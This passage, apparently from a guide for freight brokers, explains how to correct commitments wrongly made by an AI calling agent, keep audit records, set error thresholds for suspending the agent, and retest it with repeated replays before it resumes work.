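Correcting a missed detail often means changing only the company's own records. If a reviewer hears the dispatcher say "ten o'clock", the broker can move the appointment to the time she asked for and send her a corrected confirmation. If the warehouse has no slot at ten, the broker has to ask her for a different time, and should do so before the driver sets out.

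To correct a wrong commitment, the company usually has to ask the other side to give something up, and it may have no legal right to insist. Before calling the other side, an employee should listen to the recording of the disputed sentence and find out whether the dispatcher has already acted on the promise.

If the price is wrong, the employee can explain the mistake and ask the dispatcher to accept the original $1,915. If the dispatcher refuses, the broker should normally pay the extra $35. If the call costs $6 and has an even chance of recovering the $35, the broker gains $11.50 on average, but it could easily lose more than that if the carrier resents the call. It may be better to pay such a small sum and record the error.

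The employee needs to call about the Saturday promise, whatever the correction costs, because the driver will otherwise arrive at a closed warehouse. The employee can offer unloading on Friday evening, another warehouse or payment for the wait. The employee should then send a new confirmation with both the old term and the new one, and ask for a reply. Otherwise the dispatcher may assume it is a copy of the first and not read it. The broker also has to update the warehouse appointment and the amount its accounts department expects to pay, or the error will reappear when the invoice arrives.

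The original recording and booking should stay on file, with a note of who changed what and when. The law firm Ashurst describes a case study by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority of an agent that negotiates offers for consumers. The safeguards in the case study include an audit log showing that the business intervened quickly and corrected errors.

### When to stop the agent

An agent that misapplies a rule can do so on every call the company makes, whereas an employee's misunderstanding affects only her own calls. At 1,000 bookings a day, a fault affecting 3% of them produces 30 wrong bookings in a day and 210 in a week. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee. The guidance recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and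 any complaints, and that the business act especially quickly if a fault could affect many people. It concerns consumers, so it would cover a lender's calls to borrowers but not a broker's calls to carriers.

A company should decide in advance how many errors are too many. If it accepts a wrong loading time in 1% of calls, it should expect about three in a sample of 300, and four or five would not be surprising. At that rate, only about one sample in 100 would contain eight or more, so eight is a reasonable point at which to stop. However, this rule may take more than one sample to detect a higher error rate. If the true rate has risen to 3%, a single sample has only about a two-in-three chance of reaching eight.

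The broker should suspend a kind of call after a single expensive error, such as the agent recording a wrong temperature that its read-back should have caught or stating a price that the price check refused. The suspension should last while the broker looks for the cause. A person should confirm the error first. On the telecom calls in Singh and colleagues' study, an automatic rule based on the models' scores for unconfirmed actions would have kept the agent permanently suspended.

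The broker often needs to stop only one of the agent's functions. The agent can keep checking carriers' MC numbers and taking messages while employees book the refrigerated loads. The employees also need a list of what the agent left unfinished, including callbacks it promised and provisional deals awaiting approval. If the fault began with a software update, the broker should review the calls since then, starting with loads that have not yet moved.

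Before the agent resumes work, the broker can test it by playing recordings of the calls that went wrong. One successful run proves little, because an agent may pass a test once and fail it on another attempt. In EVA-Bench, the share of scenarios that an agent passed at least once in five attempts was typically 44 percentage points higher than its estimated chance of passing all five. The broker should repeat each recording several times, include some calls that the agent used to handle correctly, and have an employee approve the first real bookings.
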